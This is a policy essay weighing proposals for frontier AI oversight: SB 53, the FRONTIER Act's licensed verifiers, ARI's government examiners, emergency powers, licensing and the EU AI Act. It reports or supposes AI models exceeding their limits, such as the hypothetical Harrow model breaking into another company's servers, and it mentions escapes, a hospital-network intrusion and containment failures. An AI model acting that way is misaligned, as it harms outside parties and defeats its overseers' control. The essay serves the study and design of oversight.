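
The main objection to disclosure laws is that a company can write a weak framework and comply with it. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, and another promises only to consider suitable precautions. If both release such a model, California can penalise the first for breaking its promise but may have no case against the second, so a cautious lawyer would advise both to promise less. According to a California Assembly committee analysis,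 developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Even a strong framework helps little without such checks. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough." The penalties are small too. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. FPF notes, however, that the state laws do not clearly cap the total for a continuing violation, so penalties could add up.

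Defenders reply that publication puts pressure on companies. When every large developer has to address the same ten subjects, journalists, customers and rival companies can see whose promises are vague, and a company that weakens its framework has to explain why in public. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that exaggerates its precautions risks breaking the law. If the frameworks are weak, legislators will have the documents to prove it when they write a minimum standard.

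This is a good reply to the complaint about weak wording, because anyone can read a published framework and compare it with others. It is less convincing on whether companies keep their word. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and the evidence of a breach will often be inside the company. A ban on false statements does not help much if no outsider can tell that a statement is false.

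An early draft of SB 53 addressed this by requiring yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly, but legislators dropped the requirement before the bill passed. Illinois has now adopted an audit requirement, but it does not license the auditors, which a federal discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would do, according to FPF. Unless Congress displaces the state laws first, Illinois will be a useful comparison with California and New York, because the three states start from nearly the same rules. An audit can reveal that a company is ignoring its framework, but it can strengthen a weak framework only if the auditor must also judge whether the company's promises are good enough.

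## The case for private auditors licensed by government

Illinois will make large developers hire outside auditors, but the state will not decide who is qualified to do the work. Supporters of licensed auditing want government to make that decision. A public agency would license private bodies to audit developers, set the standard they apply, and withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. These auditors would judge both whether a company follows its precautions and whether those precautions are good enough.

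Supporters argue that licensed private auditors would avoid the weaknesses of both company self-assessment and government inspection. Companies that check themselves have a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues note that "grading their own homework" has a poor record in other industries. Government agencies do not have that incentive, but they may lack the expertise, staff and speed. CAISI, with a budget of $10 million, would struggle to keep a team inside every leading company. Private auditors can charge the companies they examine, so the profession can grow with the industry.

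### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They propose that government require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators.

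Government first chooses the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators devise ways to achieve it and apply for licences. Each company must choose a licensed regulator, so the regulators compete to find cheaper, more effective methods. Government monitors the results and can revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

The threat of losing a licence is meant to stop private regulators from competing to be lenient, since a company could otherwise hire whichever one demanded least. But the threat works only if government can see the results of each regulator's work. Car accidents are common enough to count, whereas an AI catastrophe might happen once or never, so a regulator with poor methods could look successful for years.

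### What an audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues have produced the most complete design for auditing frontier AI. Their auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. This scope is much broader than that of the state disclosure laws, which address catastrophic risks.

The auditors would examine the whole company, because tests of a single model can miss dangers that arise from how the company uses it. For example, staff may routinely switch off an effective filter. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to interviews, internal records, models' internal workings, training processes and information on how the company allocates its computing power. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its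 own premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the best of what outside assessors do now. They rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. A reader can conclude something about that system, assuming that the company gave the assessors accurate and complete information.
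- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements, and they look at risks across the company. A reader can draw conclusions about how well the company manages those risks, though it could still have hidden something important.
- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less for granted as they examine the company's systems, processes and risks. A reader would need to place much less faith in the company but could not exclude serious deception.
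- **AAL-4** allows auditors to rule out any deception large enough to matter. A reader could accept the findings without trusting the company at all.

The paper proposes that frontier developers in general start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced ones soon move up to AAL-2. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two highest levels. If auditors state the level of each audit, a company cannot easily pass off a brief test of one product as a thorough examination of its whole business.

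Because AI systems change quickly, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer applied. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, at intervals, review again after a major release or incident, and use automated tools to monitor things that change from day to day.

Brundage and colleagues also want rules to protect auditors' independence, since an auditor may hesitate to criticise a client that pays its fees. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors themselves. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who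 audit American public companies.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work first-hand, but their employers would gain from a law that created demand for such assessments.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

Two developers have since voluntarily given outside evaluators this sort of access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

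OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

These agreements show that companies can give critics access without giving up their trade secrets. They also leave important choices to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and a developer with more to hide can choose to have none. Readers may be unable to tell whether a redacted passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. A delay can matter more, because a warning about a model is most useful before its release.

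### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, want to put licensed auditing into federal law. In June 2026 they published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). It attracted attention mainly for its three-year bar on state AI laws, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its first part, on frontier AI, already included independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

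Seven weeks later the two introduced that part as a separate bill with two co-sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license the IVOs. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers into three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the tiers below it.

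| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register; report on risks from internal use every three months |
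| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The spending test partly fixes a weakness in the state laws, whose most extensive duties depend on revenue alone. Under the bill, a start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI would count as large after earning just over $50 million in three years. But a company must meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models were.

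The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

### The audit and the assessment

One of the bill's two separate checks is a yearly compliance audit, in which an outside firm examines whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports any material departures from the framework and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

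The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but a company with a weak framework could still pass this audit. The FRONTIER Act therefore adds the IVO for the very largest developers. The IVO assesses whether the framework, the company's governance and its precautions are adequate. The assessment also covers models the company uses only internally. The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

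An organisation applies for a licence by submitting a plan that describes its tests and measures, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrections and who will do the work. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The bill lets applicants choose their methods, as Hadfield and Clark recommend.

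The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proves misleading, if it loses its independence or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless it can show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. This exception gives IVOs good reason to record in writing the problems they find.

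Losing its licence is almost the only penalty an IVO faces for a disastrous mistake. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without this protection, few organisations might take on the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But victims could not sue an IVO that was merely careless.

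### A year under the bill

Harrow, a hypothetical private company, has earned $9 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development over the past three years. It is in the top tier, and the scheme is already running.

In January Harrow renews its registration, pays a fee and names everyone who owns at least 5% of the company. It cannot legally develop or operate a frontier model without this filing, but registration involves no judgement about safety.

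On 1 February Harrow's IVO finishes an assessment and sends it to the Under Secretary and Harrow at the same time, so Harrow cannot press for changes before the government sees the findings. The IVO has found that Harrow does not adequately monitor AI agents working inside the company. Harrow has until 15 February to describe what it will do about this, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. By 3 March Harrow must send the government a report that includes the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original assessment. If officials think Harrow has redacted too much, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

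In April the compliance auditor discovers that Harrow skipped a test that its framework requires before staff use a new model. This breaks the law as well as company policy, because large developers must comply with their frameworks. In May Harrow releases a model and publishes its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months it also sends the Under Secretary a summary of its assessment of the risks from internal use.

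On a Monday morning in June, engineers at Harrow realise that a model under test has broken into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt. Unlike California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if it injures no one. But the bill does not define loss of control, so Harrow's lawyers might argue about whether the break-in qualifies. If it does, Harrow has until Thursday morning to report it. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Harrow would have had 24 hours to alert a law enforcement agency.

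The IVO concludes that the break-in has invalidated part of its February assessment, so it must send a supplemental report within seven days. Its next regular assessment is due by 1 August, because it must report at least every six months. The Under Secretary can order another at any time, for example to check whether someone else can reproduce the IVO's findings.

Harrow could pay up to $1 million for each violation, and every day that a violation continues counts as a new one. An incident report filed ten days late could cost $10 million. Shutting out the IVO for a year could cost $365 million, about 12% of Harrow's average annual revenue. The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in could sue for these penalties.

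The bill is less clear about what happens if Harrow answers the IVO promptly but rejects its advice. It lists failing to respond as a violation, but not failing to make the recommended changes. The Under Secretary would have to specify by rule when corrections are mandatory. Until then, Harrow might face only bad publicity for continuing to sell a model that its IVO considers inadequately protected.

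An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding, and violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The secretary could also act without a referral.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this power as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would limit improvised actions like the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but only if officials took them on those grounds.

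The first assessments would be some way off because the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable one received its licence. If that licence were issued as soon as the rules were due, the duty would start about 18 months after the bill became law. It could take longer, because the bill sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO.

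### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVOs need a standard to apply. The FRONTIER Act requires precautions good enough that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. In the simplest reading, a model passes if B > p × L, where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

There is no agreed way to measure these quantities. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits a year, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The model passes if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 2%. One IVO might put the chance at 0.5% and approve the precautions, while another might put it at 5% and reject them. Both could have done careful work, and years might pass without an event that showed which estimate was closer.

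The benefits are also hard to estimate, and the developer, which has the best information about them, has an incentive to exaggerate. If Harrow could persuade its IVO that the model was worth $40 billion a year, the acceptable chance of catastrophe would double to 4%. The comparison also counts all of a model's benefits but only its catastrophic harms. A model could pass even if its developer neglected a cheap safeguard, as long as the benefits exceeded the risk.

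Supporters accept that measurement is difficult and argue that the law should therefore not prescribe a method. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting licensed verifiers compete to find better ways of applying it. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI. Verifiers would instead answer for real-world outcomes.

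This is a good argument for leaving test methods out of the statute. Researchers can compare two methods of finding security flaws by counting the flaws each one finds, and IVOs would have a reason to adopt the better one. The argument is weaker for the final judgement, because competition cannot reveal which estimate of the risk of a rare disaster was right. Companies might then prefer the IVO with the most optimistic estimates.

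Licensing could reduce the problem. Applicants would have to set out their measures in advance, so the Under Secretary could compare them and reject any that made approval too easy. Incident reports would also allow officials to judge IVOs by near misses instead of waiting for a catastrophe. If a company reported three losses of control in a year, officials would have reason to question the IVO that had called its controls adequate. Someone would still have to decide how much risk the benefits justify, and the bill gives that decision to private organisations, under an official whom the commerce secretary appoints.

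### Support and prospects

According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July text "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works, called it the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted clearer auditing provisions. Trahan welcomed the backing of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and said its criticisms of the draft had improved the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

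OpenAI, which had published its own policy blueprint in June, later supported the bill too. Its support suggests that at least one leading developer considers licensed auditing tolerable. A sceptic could instead infer that the bill would not constrain the company much.

Preemption of state law remains the most disputed part of the bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to it and points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That omission could weaken the audits, because an IVO sees only the records it knows to request, and an employee may be the only person who can tell it that one is missing.

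The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, had hoped a committee would amend and vote on the bill that month. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, he also wanted to add requirements for containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

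On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version and announced that the full text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

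## The case for binding standards and government examiners

Under the FRONTIER Act, private organisations would judge how much risk a model's benefits justify. Supporters of binding standards want government to make that judgement, since the public bears the risk. They want officials to write the safety standards, send federal examiners into the companies and have the power to stop a dangerous model.

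The idea gained support in Washington after the break-ins of summer 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. The senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Their draft would have overridden state AI laws.

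On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders with their minimum demands. The letter, which ARI (2026) signed and published, asks Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". It also asks for compulsory independent audits, more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. Public Knowledge also signed, although it backs the FRONTIER Act too, so supporters of government standards do not necessarily reject private auditors.

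The letter's main argument is that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts show that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The incidents are good evidence that the companies' precautions failed, but they do not show that officials would have written better ones.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, makes a fuller case for binding standards. State disclosure laws do not guarantee that companies' safety frameworks are good enough. Developers have the deepest expertise, so ARI wants them to contribute to the standards, but it adds that "input is different from authorship". ARI also says the Trump administration already regularly blocks model releases based on criteria it has not specified. With a published standard, companies would know in advance what they must do and would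 have grounds to object if an official demanded something else.

### ARI's blueprint

The blueprint covers any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has no revenue test. The regulator would review the computing threshold at fixed intervals and could lower it if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

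Each developer would file a safety framework covering five dangers: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; hacking; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation of people; and models that act against their developers' wishes or escape control. For each danger, the developer would explain how it tests its models and why those tests are sufficient. It would also state which results require it to act and when it would notify the government.

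After the companies file their first frameworks, the regulator would set minimum standards that apply to every company. It would draw on the companies' own commitments, CAISI's technical analysis, independent research and the findings of examiners, then revise the standards on a fixed cycle. If one company showed that a stronger precaution was practical, the regulator could require it of every company in the next cycle. The regulator could change the technical requirements but never lower the level of protection.

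Federal examiners would check whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework meets the standards. One team would test the models, and another, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, would examine how the company works. ARI wants both because each can find things the other would miss. Testing can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold while the company did nothing, and an inspection can reveal that the company never ran the test.

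ARI thinks no healthy market for private verification exists yet, so it would have the government do every examination at first. Once officials certified that enough private verifiers were competent in a particular area, such as biological weapons, each developer would undergo one government examination and one private one. Eventually two private verifiers might do most of the examinations, with the developer choosing one and the government assigning the other. Officials would still carry out some examinations in every area, and they alone would decide whether a framework was good enough. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on private assessors from the start.

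Developers would also have to tell the government how much of their own research AI has automated. ARI models these reports on the ones public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A developer would report every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a major change. It would state, for example, what share of its computing power goes to research that AI does autonomously and what share of the results a person examines. ARI singles out this subject because automated research could bring on every other danger sooner and make the standards obsolete between revisions.

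Under ARI's plan, if a danger arose that the standards did not cover, a senior official could order a company to stop developing, using or releasing a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent. ARI's plan would bring in a judge much sooner than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days.

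Another provision could stop models more often. ARI proposes that if a company and the regulator disagree about whether a precaution is adequate, the company should halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. An examiner's objection could then delay a model even when there is no emergency. ARI does not propose a licence, but this rule could have much the same effect on a model with disputed safeguards.

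The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Following the standards would not protect a company from lawsuits, so an injured person could still argue that the company should have done more than the government required.

### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document from November, proposes applying to AI the methods the United States uses for nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Its principle is "the more dangerous it is, the tighter the controls".

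The government would first define a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would develop the scale together. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

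The document is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4. A laboratory working with a harmless strain of bacteria can use an ordinary bench, while one working with Ebola needs sealed rooms and full protective suits. Once scientists know which organism they are handling, they know which precautions to take and do not have to negotiate them each time.

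An AI model is harder to classify by hazard than a building that holds radioactive material. Inspectors can measure how much material is in the building, but no instrument measures how much a model would help someone make a weapon. The model's abilities can also grow after officials have rated it, because users may give it better tools or more computing power. A hazard scale for AI would therefore need rules for rating a model and for reclassifying it later.

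Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. The document compares them to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which puts Pentagon staff in weapons manufacturers' factories. The examiners would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions. This limit might reassure people who fear political control of AI, but it would leave out many everyday harms.

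AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would face stricter rules. Like a new weapon, it would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before use. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could be liable for the resulting harm. According to the document, laws written for conventional weapons can now protect AI companies from such claims.

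The plan includes no general power to stop a model. An embedded examiner might find that a company lacked the safeguards for its hazard level, but the plan does not specify what would happen if the company refused to add them.

### The SAFE AI Act and emergency orders

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. The bill would require developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more, under government oversight, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Jacobs, 2026). Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government could stop models that posed "a serious and immediate danger".

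The sponsors emphasise different parts of the plan. Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself. Maloy wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used, with outsiders checking the work. Both say that states could adopt stronger protections. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so the details may change.

The wording of the emergency power will matter a great deal. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, objects that "serious and immediate danger" is a matter of judgement and can't be measured. It makes the same complaint about California's November proposals, which would let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit how far AI could improve itself. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network during a test, and its developer switches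 it off an hour later. One official might see no immediate danger because the model is off, while another might see one because the company plans to restart it the next day.

A precise trigger would reduce such disputes but might exclude an unforeseen danger. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Officials would then have to estimate a model's possible harm before acting, and the developer would have much of the information needed for that estimate. ARI's plan leaves the trigger fairly general and relies on a court to prevent abuse.

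An order to stop a model also achieves nothing if the company cannot carry it out. Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Bureau of AI article recommends that organisations practise shutdowns, record how long they take and find out which other systems stop working.

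### Licensing

An emergency order requires the government to show that a model is dangerous, while a licence requires the developer to show that it is safe enough.

The difference between licensing and emergency powers matters most when the evidence is unclear. In 2025, for example, developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. An official with only an emergency power might have been unable to stop those models, while a licensing official could have refused permission until the developers added safeguards or produced better evidence. Licensing therefore protects better against dangers that tests have missed, but it also holds back some models that would have been harmless.

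Congress has discussed licensing since at least 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, the first of five pillars in a framework that CSET summarised. *Vision Into Action* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, recommended licences for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Developers would have to prove that their systems were suitable for release, and auditors inside government, or accredited by it, could prohibit a release. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is the newest bill to require permission before release.

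Hawley and Blumenthal now favour an intermediate step. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a penalty of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The department would then use the results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, according to the text on congress.wiki. Congress would therefore have test evidence before deciding what a licence should require.

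Compulsory testing has gained support from a company that would have to undergo it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for mandatory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before their release. Only seven months earlier, Microsoft had agreed to voluntary testing. It wants governments to build on industry's existing practices but keep authority over the requirements. It also wants a debate about whether some capabilities should be off limits. Support from one large developer weakens the claim that no company could accept compulsory testing, though it does not show that such testing would work.

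In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed principles for AI law that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Mandatory testing would inform the government, but if developers could release a model whatever the result, testing would protect the public only if officials had another power to act. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* tries to solve this problem without requiring a permit. Developers would have to test every model before release and add adequate safeguards to any model with dangerous capabilities.

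For some capabilities, no safeguard may be enough. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies that would permanently ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The ban would apply even if a developer proved that its system was safe.

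### The European Union's rules in practice

The European Union already has binding rules for frontier models. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

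Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to test them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attackers. These duties are broad, and the article does not specify which test a company must use or how much risk is too much.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they are complying with the Act, and those that do not must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

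Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and then assesses each model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The developer sets risk levels in advance, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In most cases it must also bring in independent outside evaluators. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the same four risks and sections on risk tiers and on deciding which risks to accept.

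The chapter covers some incidents that California's law leaves out. A developer has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt.

The AI Office can demand documents and information from developers. If these are not enough to show whether a company is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then require the company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, far above California's maximum for a single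 violation.

The EU phased in these rules. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including through fines, began only on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act. They would delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but leave the main safety duties for frontier models in place.

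The European system has strong powers to investigate and punish but does not require a licence, so a developer that has done its own assessment can release a model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. The developer also sets its own levels of acceptable risk, although it must justify them. ARI and the hazard-level document would have government set those levels.

A company can also produce the right documents without making its models safe enough. METR (2025), whose staff evaluate frontier models, published a template for safety frameworks based mainly on the European chapter. It warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels" or represented the best current practice. A regulator that received a framework copied from the template would still have to check whether the company's precautions worked.

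The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, last for safety, while calling the EU a leader in safety regulation. Mistral's ranking is weak evidence that the EU's rules have failed, because the index came out in July, before the Commission could impose fines, and the same rules cover Anthropic, which ranked first.

### Writing standards before the science exists

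Critics of binding standards say that nobody yet knows what to put in them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposals for federal law, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a commentary in favour of licensed private verifiers, applies this objection to government testing. It argues that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but "still can’t say when we’ve tested enough to call a system safe". The writer expects a market of competing verifiers to develop the missing science faster than a government laboratory would.

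The objection is much stronger against some standards than others. A regulator doesn't need a new theory of AI safety to require a company to run the tests it promised, guard its model weights and keep dangerous experiments off other people's computers, and examiners can check whether the company complied. The regulator would have far more trouble setting the highest acceptable chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic. Public officials may have more right than private auditors to set that limit, but they can't measure the actual chance any more accurately.

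ARI proposes starting with what developers can already do and raising the standards as researchers learn more. The first standards would draw on the companies' existing frameworks, so the regulator would not have to invent everything. Each round of examinations would produce evidence for the next. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill takes a similar approach, since the government would test models before recommending rules for licensing them.

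How well this works depends on the length of the revision cycle, which ARI does not specify. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year. Under a yearly cycle, a test that was hard when introduced could be trivial by the time the regulator replaced it. ARI expects the quarterly reports on automated research to warn officials when this is happening, and the emergency power to cover dangers that arise between revisions.

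The rule against lowering protection could also keep useless requirements in place. Suppose the regulator requires a filter that later turns out not to work. ARI would allow the regulator to drop it as long as the public was no less safe, but the regulator might struggle to prove this if researchers still disagreed about how to measure safety. Companies could then have to keep paying for the filter. The regulator could reduce this risk by stating the result it wants, such as preventing novices from getting help with a pathogen, and letting each company choose how to achieve it. Examiners would then need a reliable way to test whether each company had succeeded.

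## The case for overseeing uses instead of models

It is hard to establish that a model is safe, partly because the same output can be harmless or harmful. A persuasive email to a stranger may be an advertisement or the start of a fraud. Some researchers conclude that governments should focus on what people and organisations do with AI, and on protecting whatever a criminal or a faulty product might damage.

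The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe an attacker who uses AI to scan social media for personal details, pick out an employee of a large company and write that person a convincing message. Each task looks ordinary by itself. Only the attacker's software connects them, and the model that writes the message has no information about the other tasks. If the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, it will either turn away honest marketers or fail to stop the attacker. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

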